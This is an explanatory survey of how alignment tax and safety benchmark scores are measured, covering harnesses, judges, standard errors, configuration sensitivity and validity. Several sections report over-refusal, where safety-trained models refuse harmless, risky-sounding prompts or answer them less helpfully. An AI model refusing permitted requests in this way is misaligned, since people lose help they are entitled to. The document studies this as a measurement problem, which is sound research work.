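# Measurement uncertainty in reported alignment tax and safety benchmark scores

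## What an alignment tax figure is and how a benchmark score is produced

An alignment tax is the capability that an AI model loses when its developers train it to be safer or to follow human intentions more closely. Researchers usually report it as the model's benchmark score before alignment training minus its score afterwards. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A model that scores 80% before the training and 77% after it has an alignment tax of 3 percentage points (pp).

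Both scores depend on the model and on the configuration, which is the full set of choices behind a score: the wording of the prompt, any solved examples in it, the test software, the rules for choosing each piece of output, and the scoring rule. If those choices can move a score by several points, a tax of 3 pp may reflect the configuration rather than the training.

### Origin and definition

The term "alignment tax" originally had a wider meaning. A reference entry on the EA Forum defines it as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. The entry cites a 2017 piece by Eliezer Yudkowsky on added development time and a 2020 talk by Paul Christiano, who distinguished getting developers to pay the tax from finding ways to reduce it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits the first study of the tax in language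 models to Askell and colleagues' *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). That study looked for simple ways to make a text assistant helpful, honest and harmless.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a well-known early measurement of alignment tax. InstructGPT, the models that OpenAI made by fine-tuning GPT-3 on human preferences, did worse than GPT-3 on some public datasets: the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and DROP, the sentence-completion set HellaSwag, and a French-to-English translation set. The paper describes this as an example of an "alignment tax". Mixing in further training on the original pretraining text greatly reduced the declines. A model can also score lower on benchmarks and still become more useful to the people who use it. According to the paper, public datasets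 of this kind do not reflect how customers use the models, and human raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

For years researchers took the before-and-after difference without a formal definition, as Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, observed. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, wrote the usual calculation down. In slightly simplified notation it is

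Δ = Φ(θ₀; D) − Φ(θ₁; D)

where θ₀ stands for the model's parameters before safety training, θ₁ for its parameters afterwards, D for a suite of general test sets, and Φ for the metric that turns performance on D into a number. A positive Δ is a loss. Some papers reverse the sign. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, subtracts the earlier score from the later one, so a reported −3.52 points is a tax of 3.52 pp.

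*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that sets the tax to zero whenever the score rises. This discards the chance gains that would otherwise offset chance losses.

The "before" model also differs between papers, so papers that apply the same formula can measure different things. Ouyang and colleagues compared against GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text. Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, whose makers had already trained them to follow instructions, so their tax is the performance lost to further safety training. Yuan's baseline had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on financial filings.

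### Three quantities that share the name

Alignment tax most often means lost accuracy on general tasks such as mathematics, coding or exam questions. *Safety Tax* (Huang et al., 2025) uses its title phrase for this loss in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. It found that safety training made the models less harmful but also less accurate.

Other researchers count harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. Two benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, are designed for this. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes their prompts as risky-sounding but harmless in context. A typical example would be a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. In *PolicyAlign* (2026), ordinary safety fine-tuning lowered one model's compliance with such prompts from 94.4% to 81.6%. The paper reports general capability separately.

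Refusals are only part of the alignment tax. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) had a language model compare answers from a safety-trained model with answers from a copy whose refusal mechanism they had disabled. They measured the tax as the share of comparisons in which the copy's answer was judged more helpful. On XSTest and OR-Bench, the difference in refusal rates was much smaller than this share, because the safety-trained model often answered but gave less information. Leaving ties aside, two equally helpful models would produce a share of 50%, whereas a difference between their scores would be zero.

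A third quantity is the capability lost at a fixed safety level. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, sets a safety test and a tolerated violation rate, assumes training that brings the model down to that rate, and then asks how much capability has been lost. This corrects a weakness of the plain difference. Suppose two training methods each lower accuracy by 2 pp, but one leaves harmful answers on 1% of dangerous requests and the other on 10%. The plain difference is the same for both, although the first method leaves the model much safer. With a fixed safety level, however, any error in the safety score also affects the tax figure. Canale adds that papers define "safety level" differently, which limits comparison between them.

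A single score can reflect more than one of these quantities. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) measured refusals on ordinary benchmarks, including the mathematics set GSM8K and the exam set MMLU, and found that one existing safety method often rejected harmless queries at double-digit rates. A refused mathematics problem is normally scored as a wrong answer, so a lower score may reflect over-refusal rather than weaker reasoning.

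Some papers use the term even more broadly. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) defines a "safety tax" as the gap between a model's refusal rate on sensitive survey questions and its refusal rate on benign ones (23.9% against 12.4% across the instruction-tuned models tested), so there is no "before" model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes the complexity of implementing a safety technique in the tax. Young's definition is geometric. It assumes that a model encodes safety and each capability as directions in its internal representation space, and sets the tax rate to the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space that the capability directions span. With one capability at an angle α to safety, the rate is cos²α, so an angle of 60° gives 0.25 and a right angle gives zero. This rate is a property of the representation and is not measured in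 percentage points, so it can't be compared directly with a drop on MMLU. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes the evidence under this heading as measuring "distinct aspects" of a trade-off, which understates the differences.

### From a multiple-choice item to a score

A benchmark item might consist of the question "Which planet orbits the Sun fastest?", the options Venus, Mercury, Mars and Earth, and the answer key B. A harness is the software that sends such items to a model and turns its outputs into a score. It first places the question and options in a template. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared the templates of four harnesses for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions. The template in EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness includes an instruction to think step by step. OpenAI's simple-evals includes the same instruction and also requires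 a last line with the word "Answer" and a letter. Groq's openbench requires that last line but doesn't include the instruction to think. The template in the code for OpenAI's gpt-oss models requests only the final letter.

The harness may add a chat template around this text, which consists of markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Chat models are trained to work with these markers, while models that have learned only to predict text don't particularly need them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) therefore tested its base models on MMLU without a chat template and its fine-tuned models with one. This is a sensible way to test each fairly, but the difference between the two scores would mix the effect of training with the effect of the template.

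The harness can also put few-shot examples, which are solved questions in the same format, before the planet question. The same paper used ten examples for the science test ARC-Challenge and none for MMLU.

The model then assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Decoding settings are the rules for picking one. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. A temperature above zero makes the pick random, and a higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. The default temperature also varies. According to Epoch AI, it is 0 in EleutherAI's harness for models reached over an online interface, 0.5 in simple-evals and openbench, and 1.0 in the gpt-oss code.

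One of the two main ways to score an answer is log-probability scoring, in which the harness compares the probabilities the model assigns to the offered answers and takes the highest as its choice. The model doesn't generate any text. If the correct answer is "B" and the model gives "B" a probability of 0.30, "A" 0.20, "C" and "D" 0.05 each, and the word "The" the remaining 0.40, the item counts as correct. Under greedy decoding, the same model would have started with "The", and the rest of the sentence might have led to any answer or none.

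In free-form scoring, the model writes a response and the scorer extracts an answer from the text, typically by searching for a pattern such as "Answer: B". A model that writes "Mercury" without a letter may score zero.

Free-form and log-probability scoring usually give the same answer. Zahraei and colleagues read the probabilities of the survey options at the first token of each response, and the most likely option matched the written answer in 92.5% of the cases where the model gave one. The probabilities also showed a preferred option when the model refused to answer. This matters for the alignment tax because training that makes a model refuse more often will lower its free-form score but may not change its log-probability score.

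Extraction can go badly wrong without anyone noticing. One of Yuan's tasks asked a 4-billion-parameter model to pull a company's ticker symbol, a section name and a date from a passage written like a financial filing. Partway through preference training, accuracy under strict text matching averaged 61.6% over eight training runs. When Yuan rescored the same outputs with a rule that ignored differences of form, such as "1" for "Item 1", accuracy was 98.8%. The model still found the right section but wrote its name differently.

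The planet question is marked 1 or 0, and accuracy is the mean of these marks over all items. The harness also needs a policy for items that produce no answer. In a test of companies that host open models, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and marked them wrong if they still failed, which lowered the scores of unreliable hosts. Many papers then average the scores from several datasets. The general capability score of Sun, Zhang and colleagues is a mean over six datasets, so small gains on some can hide a large loss on another.

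### From a harmful request to a judge's label

A harmful request, such as how to get into a neighbour's locked car, has no answer key. The harness applies a template and decoding settings, as with the planet question, and the model writes a response. Suppose the response warns that car theft is a crime, then explains half of a working method. The harness puts the request, the response and a written definition of refusal into a second prompt and sends it to a judge, a language model that labels another model's responses. The harness then extracts the label from the judge's reply and averages the labels over all requests.

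Whether the half-answer counts as a refusal depends on how refusal is defined. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) uses a true-or-false judge prompt that classifies partial compliance with harmful details as compliance, so the half-answer is not a refusal. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 reserved for partial, heavily hedged answers. The half-answer would score somewhere in the middle, and its effect on a refusal rate would depend on the cutoff the researchers chose.

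Responses to harmless requests are scored the same way, except that a refusal counts against the model. *SpecAlign* (2026) tells its judge to overlook brief safety notes if the answer has substance. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* uses three labels (direct answer, direct refusal, indirect refusal) and counts both kinds of refusal. It then averages the refusal rates from 962 OR-Bench prompts and 214 XSTest prompts. If the two rates are weighted equally, each XSTest prompt counts about 4.5 times as much as an OR-Bench prompt.

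Some researchers search the response for stock refusal phrases instead of using a judge. This measures the refusal rate rather than safety, because a response can be harmless without being a refusal. For one base model, *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 16.9% by phrase matching and a safety score of 49.1% from the benchmark's official judge. The gap comes from incoherent or repetitive responses, which contained no refusal but which the judge correctly labelled non-harmful.

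### Random error, systematic error and the standard error

Random error is the part of a result that varies unpredictably between repetitions. Sampling at a temperature above zero and the chance selection of test questions both produce it, and averaging reduces it. Systematic error pushes every repetition in the same direction, as when a search pattern misses correct answers in an unexpected format. A larger test makes the score more precise but leaves this error in place. Whether something is an error depends on the measurand, the exact quantity that a measurement should determine. Marking a refused mathematics problem wrong is a mistake in a test of mathematical ability but appropriate in a test of usefulness.

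A systematic error that affects the "before" and "after" models equally cancels in the subtraction, which is the best reason to trust a tax figure more than either of the scores behind it. But alignment training changes how models phrase their answers and how often they refuse, and templates and extraction rules handle these features badly. Strict matching in Yuan's study penalised a habit that the training had caused, so the whole error would have appeared as a tax.

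The standard error puts a size on random error. For a benchmark score it usually means the standard deviation that the score would show if researchers repeatedly drew new sets of items, of the same size, from the same pool of possible questions. If a model answers a proportion p of n independent items correctly, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 80% accuracy on 300 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/300) = 0.023, or about 2.3 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors to each side, from about 75.5% to 84.5%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many items.

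An alignment tax is the difference between two scores, so its uncertainty depends on the errors in both. If the two models answered separate sets of 300 items, each with about 80% accuracy, each score would have a standard error of 2.3 pp, and the difference would have a standard error of √2 × 2.3, or 3.3 pp. Both models normally answer the same items, which tends to reduce the standard error of the difference because hard questions are hard for both. *SAVeR²* counts gains as zero, so chance gains cannot offset chance losses. If the true tax were zero and the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3.3 pp, the reported tax would therefore average about 1.3 pp.

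The 2.3 pp covers only the choice of items and assumes that everything else about the measurement, including the trained model, stays the same. Yuan trained the same model eight times with different random seeds, and decided in advance to call a capability preserved only if 90% intervals for the change stayed within 5 pp of zero. On a task that required structured commands, the average loss was 3.52 pp, and whether it met this criterion depended on which source of variation the interval covered. The spread between the eight runs implies an interval for the loss of roughly 2.5 to 4.6 pp, which is within the limit. The interval that Yuan calculated over the test items went outside the limit, so the capability did not count as preserved. Neither interval covers changes to the prompt, decoding settings or scoring rule, all of which Yuan held fixed.

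## Five views of why scores move

Researchers disagree about how much it matters that an interval like Yuan's leaves out the prompt, the decoding settings and the scoring rule. Some concentrate on sampling error, which an evaluator can compute from the scores on individual questions. Others mainly blame the configuration, crude scoring, poor reporting, or the lack of agreement about what a score means. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because most of the papers behind them study only one source of error.

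### Sampling error

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats an evaluation as an experiment. The questions in a benchmark are treated as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions, and the aim is to estimate how well the model would do on that population. Chance is then enough to explain many puzzling results. In Miller's invented example, one model leads on a mathematics benchmark and its rival leads on two others, so the rival looks better overall. Correct standard errors reverse that impression, because only the mathematics lead is too large to be explained by chance.

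Evaluators often leave error bars out or compute them wrongly, which strengthens the case for starting here. Reading tests such as DROP ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may miss them all. Allowing for this roughly tripled the standard error on DROP in Miller's calculation. Another common mistake makes the error too large. When two models answer the same questions, the standard error of the difference is

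SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · SE_A · SE_B · r)

where r is the correlation between their scores on individual questions. Two models with standard errors of 2.3 pp have a standard error of 3.3 pp for the difference if r is 0, 2.3 pp if r is 0.5, and about 1.0 pp if r is 0.9. A model before and after safety training is largely the same model, so a high correlation is plausible, and a paired analysis could detect a much smaller alignment tax than the two separate error bars suggest.

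Miller's formulas can also be used to test whether a prompt template affects scores. If both models run under one stated configuration, a defender of this view can call that configuration a condition of the experiment rather than a source of error.

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) ask evaluators to make their statistical assumptions explicit. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An alignment tax is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean a loss on a particular set of 300 questions or a loss on questions of that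 kind, which is harder to establish.

Neither work claims that sampling error bars are enough for most comparisons, and Miller explicitly sets aside the merits of particular evaluations. That stronger claim is closer to what readers assume when they see two scores whose error bars don't overlap. It holds only if the configuration has little effect on the difference between the scores, and adding questions can't test whether that is true.

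### The model together with its configuration

*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) argues that the claim "A is safer than B" is incomplete without the evaluation configuration. Several configurations are usually reasonable, and benchmark papers often don't specify which to use. If A wins under some of them and B under others, the verdict depends on the evaluator's choice as well as on the models.

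Li and colleagues turn this argument into a count. They fix a set C of acceptable configurations and test both models under each. N₊ is the number of configurations in which A scores higher, and N₋ the number in which B does. The share of configurations that go against the majority is

ρ = min(N₊, N₋) / |C|

Suppose A scores higher in 30 of 48 configurations, B in 15, and they tie in 3. Then ρ is 15/48, or about 0.31. A value of zero means no choice within the set can reverse the verdict, and the maximum of 0.5 means an even split. Every configuration used the same questions, so the choice of questions could not cause a reversal. The researchers also fixed the list in advance and included only settings documented in existing practice. On every benchmark they tested, changing the configuration could reverse the order of at least one pair of models.

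The same count would work for an alignment tax, with the model before training as A and the model after training as B. If both N₊ and N₋ were above zero, whether training appeared to lower the model's score would depend on the configuration.

Li and colleagues tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and limit their claims to that setting. They don't present their configurations as a representative sample of what evaluators do, so a ρ of 0.31 is not the probability that a published comparison is wrong. Also, ρ counts reversals without measuring their size. Two models that are almost equally safe will switch ranks after trivial changes in configuration, which matters little to anyone choosing between them.

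*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) applies the idea to scaffolds, the programs around a model that give it tools, steps or helper agents. The choice of scaffold may favor some models over others. Gringras used language models to help build the evaluation pipeline, and separately analyzes the overlap between those models and the models under test.

### Crude scoring

Earlier studies found that slight changes to a template can move scores a lot, even though developers train chat models on instructions in many wordings, which should make them fairly insensitive to such changes. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this movement to the scoring. A new template changes how a model phrases its answer, and a rigid scoring rule fails to recognise the new phrasing, so the score falls although the answer is still right. The 37-point gap Yuan found between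 strict and lenient text matching is an error of this kind.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models with twelve templates, comparing conventional scoring with a language-model judge that checked whether each response meant the same as the answer key. With the judge, scores varied far less between templates and the models' ranking stayed nearly the same. On the mathematics set MATH, a rule-based scorer that recognises equivalent expressions was about as stable as the judge, which suggests that the judge was not merely smoothing over real differences. The remedy is therefore competent scoring, with or without a language model.

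The researchers also had people mark a sample of the answers. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either right under all twelve templates or wrong under all twelve. That is high agreement, but correctness still changed with the template on the other 27%. Those changes largely cancelled out in the average. Some of the sensitivity therefore comes from the models themselves, and it is easier to see in individual answers than in average scores.

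On the multiple-choice tests, the conventional method scored log-probabilities, whereas the judge read written answers. The comparison therefore changed what was scored as well as how it was scored, so part of the improvement may come from measuring something different rather than from correcting mistakes. Li and colleagues make this point about the two methods in general, which is why they also calculate reversals within each method separately.

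It is also uncertain how far the argument extends to safety scores. The judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* had an answer key, while a judge of harmful responses has only a definition of harm. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that rewording the judge's prompt could swap models in the middle of a safety ranking, although the safest and least safe models kept their places. Replacing a search pattern with a judge can therefore remove one source of variation but add another, the wording of the judge's prompt.

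### Benchmarks as instruments

Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) argue in *Metrology for AI* that a benchmark is a measuring instrument, and that AI researchers routinely report differences without checking whether the instrument can detect them. An engineer who reports a length is expected to know how small a difference the measuring device can detect. A metre stick, for example, can't show which of two sheets of paper is thicker. The paper takes its terms from metrology, the science of measurement. Precision is how closely repeated measurements agree, and resolution is the smallest change the instrument can detect. Changing the measurement procedure creates a new instrument.

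Metrology also separates two kinds of precision. Repeatability is the agreement between measurements made with the same operator, equipment and other conditions. Reproducibility is the agreement when such conditions change. Eight runs in one laboratory with one prompt can show only repeatability. Comparing alignment taxes across papers depends on reproducibility, because the papers differ in software, prompts and judges.

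Welty and colleagues applied these ideas to WS353, a set of 353 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. Researchers used it to rank systems by how well their predictions matched the average ratings. When Welty and colleagues compared four systems with each rater individually, the results overlapped so much that they concluded WS353 could not be used to distinguish the systems. That conclusion may be too strong, because their test statistics correspond to a test for independent samples, even though all four systems were compared with the same raters. A paired test of the kind Miller recommends might have found a difference.

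Their better evidence comes from twice collecting new ratings for the same words. The systems stayed in the same order, but scores fell so far that the worst system's score on the original ratings was higher than the best system's score on one of the new sets. Anyone comparing scores from two papers that used different ratings would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) follows a similar approach for safety. It validates a scoring tool called SimpleAudit by checking that its scores distinguish ordinary models from less safe copies whose refusal behaviour has been removed, depend mainly on the model under test, and stabilise over repeated runs. These checks show that the tool detects something related to safety, but the paper leaves it to the team deploying the model to decide whether that is what a particular hospital or bank needs to know.

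### Validity

Those who put validity first ask whether a score represents what people take it to represent. They argue that a precise interval is of little use if nobody has established what the number means. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, apply this argument to benchmarks presented as measures of general ability. Any test set is finite, specific and shaped by the context in which someone made it, so it can't represent "language understanding" as a whole, however many questions it contains. They don't deny that such tests are useful, but they object to the claims that people build on them.

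Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, give the argument a statistical form. A benchmark score is an inference about capability, they say, and every inference of this kind assumes some theory of what capability is. The usual practice of averaging correct answers corresponds to classical test theory, which psychologists developed for people. It treats an observed score as a true score plus random error that averages out to zero. For AI systems, Jo and Wilson propose a longer equation:

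φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here φᵢ is the observed result on question i, θᵢ is the underlying capability on it, and εᵢ is random error. The terms between θᵢ and εᵢ are systematic shifts caused by the wording xᵢ, by settings h such as temperature, and by the context c, such as a system prompt. A benchmark usually has one wording per question, all produced by the same people or process. Wording may then shift results in the same direction on many questions, and those shifts don't average out.

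The choice of theory can also change the result. Item response theory, which many standardized exams use, weights questions by their difficulty and by how well they separate strong from weak candidates. In Jo and Wilson's experiments, one model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on the task with easier questions. An alignment tax of 3 pp on hard questions could therefore be a different loss of ability from a tax of 3 pp on easy ones.

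Jo and Wilson accept that no single theory is right for every purpose, and that developers can use benchmarks as quick engineering checks. But they demand that evaluators state what a higher score should mean and which sources of variation they held fixed. This is reasonable for alignment taxes, because papers already use the term for lost accuracy, needless refusals and less helpful answers, and better statistics can't reconcile results that concern different quantities.

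### Rankings and absolute scores

Comparing models by rank instead of score might seem to avoid all these problems. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt observes that the ranking of models on image-recognition tests carried over from one dataset to another, though their accuracy figures did not. He argues that rankings were therefore the useful scientific product of those benchmarks. The four systems in the WS353 experiment also kept their order, which fits this pattern.

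The argument helps little with alignment taxes. A tax figure measures how much a score fell, and ranking a model before and after training shows only whether the score fell. Hardt also says that the stability of rankings does not extend to multi-task benchmarks for language models, where adding a weak model to the comparison can change the order of the top models.

Hardt's more relevant explanation of unstable rankings is that models differ in how much test-like material they saw in training, so a weaker model may score higher because it is better prepared. The suggested correction is to give every model the same task-specific training before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that a version of this correction that needs no separate training data made model rankings on two mathematics tests agree much more closely. Safety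 training might likewise make a model less familiar with a test format without reducing the ability the test is meant to measure. If brief preparation restored the lost points, few people would call the drop a loss of capability. Like Jo and Wilson's, this is an argument about validity, or what a score represents.

### Where the views fit together

Jo and Wilson's equation can represent most of these concerns. Miller's methods estimate the random error ε. Li and colleagues study the systematic shifts, and Hua and colleagues argue that better scoring would greatly reduce some of them. Raji and colleagues question whether θ stands for anything as general as people claim. The kind of instrument report Welty and colleagues want would describe all of these.

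Some work draws on more than one of these views. Welty and colleagues take validity from psychology because, as they describe it, metrology has no such concept. Metrology does recognise that an incomplete definition leaves a range of true values instead of one, which is close to the complaint about alignment taxes. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), on the validity of language model benchmarks, recommends both defining the phenomenon and using statistical methods to compare models. An evaluator can also extend NIST's distinction from questions to configurations, and report the tax either under one stated configuration or across a range of them.

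### The questions that divide them

The most basic disagreement is over the size of each effect. If changing the template, software or judge typically moves a score by a fraction of a point, sampling error will dominate and Miller's methods will be enough in practice. If it typically moves the score by several points, those methods will not be enough for a tax of 3 pp.

Even a large effect does no harm if it cancels in the subtraction. Let b stand for the shift that a configuration causes in a model's score. Then

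reported tax = true tax + (b_before − b_after) + random error

A template that adds 4 pp to a model's scores both before and after safety training doesn't change the measured tax, but one that adds 4 pp before and only 1 pp after makes a true tax of 3 pp appear as 6 pp. The part of a configuration's effect that differs between models is called an interaction. Jo and Wilson's equation describes one model at a time and does not specify whether its shifts differ between models. Li and colleagues found large interactions, but they compared models from three different developers. Two versions of one model have more in common, which should make the interaction smaller, although safety training also affects phrasing and refusals, which could make it larger.

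People also disagree about whether different configurations measure the same thing. If log-probability and free-form scoring both estimate the same quantity, the gap between their results is uncertainty and belongs in the error bar. If they measure different quantities, combining them is like averaging a person's height and weight. But if every small change of wording counted as measuring a different quantity, each score would be exact for its own configuration, and no two papers that used different prompts could be compared.

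The last disagreement is about how much work it takes to produce an uncertainty budget, a table of every source of uncertainty and its size. Each source has to be measured. *SafetyRepro* needed 1,764 passes through test sets of about 300 questions, or roughly half a million scored items, for three small models and five benchmarks. For an alignment tax, the safety training itself would also have to be repeated. But *When No Benchmark Exists* reports that ten runs per model were enough to bring SimpleAudit's scores within about one point on a 100-point scale. Those runs repeated a single configuration, though, and a budget also has to cover changes between configurations.

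## How far prompt wording and few-shot examples move scores

On single tasks, reformatting a prompt could change the accuracy of 2023 models by tens of percentage points. On stronger models from 2025 and 2026, the change is usually a few points, and better scoring methods often reduce it further. On safety tests, a model's average score can also stay nearly the same while its answers to individual requests switch from safe to unsafe.

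### How a prompt changes an answer

A model's probabilities for the next token depend on all the text before it, so even a change that a human reader would ignore can shift them. In the earlier planet question, the model gave "B" a probability of 0.30 and "A" 0.20. If replacing a colon with a dash moved 0.06 from "B" to "A", log-probability scoring would mark the item wrong. Such shifts matter most when the model has no strong preference between answers.

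Prompts with the same wording can still differ in formatting. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) varied the capitalization of words such as "Question", the separator after them, the spacing, and the style of the option labels. One prompt might begin with "Question:" and label the options "A)" and "B)", while another begins with "QUESTION-" and labels them "1." and "2.".

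Option order and labels affect scores because models favour some positions and symbols regardless of the options' content. A model that tends to pick "A" when unsure will score higher on a test where "A" is often right. Seleznyov and colleagues tested a correction that averages the probability a model gives each label over a batch of questions and removes that average from every answer. It significantly narrowed the gap between the best and worst formats on six of eight models, so label preference probably causes part of the format effect. The correction did worse on data in which one answer was right 90% of the time, where a preference for that label is justified.

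The wording of the instruction affects training as well as labels. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, fine-tuned small models on the same examples in several wordings and compared the parameter changes for each wording. For 57 to 64% of the parameters, the changes went in opposite directions under different wordings. Learning a task under one phrasing therefore carries over only partly to another.

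Few-shot examples show a model both how to solve the task and what form the answer should take. Models trained only to predict text depend on them heavily. In Sadrieh and Štefánik's tests, the base version of Qwen3-8B scored 0.434 without examples, on a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap with the reference answer, and 0.660 with four. After ordinary instruction training, the model scored 0.634 without examples. The training therefore appears to raise the score by 0.200 if the base model gets no examples, and to lower it by 0.026 if the base model gets four. An alignment tax measured against a base model could also change sign depending on how many examples the base model gets.

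The choice and order of few-shot examples also affect scores. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) lists Zhao and colleagues (2021) and Lu and colleagues (2022) among the early work on this effect. Later studies of formatting, including that of Seleznyov and colleagues, usually fix the examples and their order to isolate the effect of formatting, so their figures exclude variation from the examples. Hua and colleagues provide some evidence on newer models. Their twelve prompts for the mathematics set MATH varied both the template and the solved examples, and a few differed only in the examples. Accuracy still varied little, so the choice of examples had a small effect on average accuracy on that test.

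### The early studies

The best-known figure comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023). The paper used a grammar to generate prompt formats with the same meaning, drew ten at random for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, and recorded the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy. The largest gap across the tasks and several models was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. The median was 7.5 points, and it would have been larger with more than ten formats. The effect persisted with larger models, more examples and instruction training.

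Sclar and colleagues' comparison of models matters more for the alignment tax. They found that when either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 pp in one format, the other led by at least 2 pp in a second format 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 items. In those cases, an evaluator who used one format and a correct paired test would have reported a real difference, but the choice of format would have determined which model led. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, so the effect of format was largely an interaction with the model and would not cancel when subtracting one model's score from another's.

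Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, in *State of What Art?*, changed the wording of the instruction instead of its format. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write paraphrases, checked them by hand, and kept about 5,000. The full study covered 20 models and 39 tasks and produced about 6.5 million scored answers. When the task was to give a word without a certain letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in the instruction lowered one Flan-T5 model's accuracy by 28 points on average and raised a larger one's by 46.

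The accuracies that the paper lists for this task are all multiples of 1/26, which suggests one item per letter of the alphabet, so each could have a standard error of about 10 pp. The paper also reports that 15 of 25 tasks had two paraphrases whose model rankings mostly disagreed. But around 200 paraphrases per task make about 20,000 pairs, and the pair that disagrees most is weak evidence about a typical pair. A test across all paraphrases at once gives stronger evidence, and it found significant differences on 21 of the 25 tasks. Some of those differences may reflect the form of the answers, because the scoring was mostly exact text matching.

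*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on MMLU while changing the order of the options, the option symbols, the instructions, the examples and the scoring method. Some models moved by as many as eight places on the leaderboard. Replacing A, B, C and D with other symbols lowered every model's accuracy. Shuffling the options in three subjects lowered Yi-6B's score by 8.3 points, raised Llama-2-13B-chat's by 6.0, and reversed the order of about 12 of the 55 pairs of models. Several models in this test were only a point or two apart, and with roughly 300 questions even a little noise would reorder them. The larger shifts are harder to explain by chance.

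Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, also shuffled the contents of the options and found that every model they tested lost accuracy, some more than others. If the original order were like any other, shuffling should raise some scores and lower others, so a loss for every model suggests that the models had some familiarity with the published version. Alzahrani and colleagues suspect something similar for the least stable models but could not check because the training data are not public.

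### Newer models

Large models from 2025 are less sensitive to format. Seleznyov and colleagues compared two of them with two small open models on ten tasks. GPT-4.1's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.0 pp across formats and a gap of 3.2 pp between the best and worst. The corresponding figures were 1.5 and 4.5 pp for DeepSeek V3, 5.2 and 16.1 pp for Llama 3.1 8B, and 5.8 and 19.0 pp for Qwen 2.5 7B. On some tasks, the gap still reached 8 to 10 pp for the large models. Majority voting across several formats reduced the average gap to 1.8 pp for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 pp for DeepSeek V3.

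*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports an even smaller effect. Eight models answered 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test under three conditions: no special prompt, an expert persona, and a constrained format. No model's scores differed significantly between conditions. The leading models also passed equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is smaller than a margin chosen as negligible. Passing is stronger evidence of a negligible effect than a non-significant result alone. But those models scored 97 to 99% throughout, which left little room for variation. A separate set of small models also showed no significant difference, though none passed the equivalence test.

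Xie, Liang and colleagues analysed 132,000 prompt variants in *Beyond Prompt Engineering* and found that higher average performance came with lower variance. This is partly arithmetic, because scores near 100% must be close to one another. A model may therefore look insensitive to prompts on an easy benchmark and sensitive on a hard one. Safety training that lowers accuracy could also make a score more sensitive to the prompt.

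Large models can also be sensitive to formatting. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) tested about 30 characters, mostly punctuation marks, as the delimiter in MMLU prompts. Llama 3.1 70B's score ranged from 64.2 to 80.2%, a gap of 16 points, and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters had gaps of 18 to 29 points. The best character differed between models. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that frontier models' sensitivity is qualitatively similar to that of smaller open models, and that typing errors lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by roughly 2%. The typing-error result is only partly comparable with results for formatting changes, because a typing error damages the question itself and may slow even a careful human reader, whereas changing "A)" to "1." leaves the question intact.

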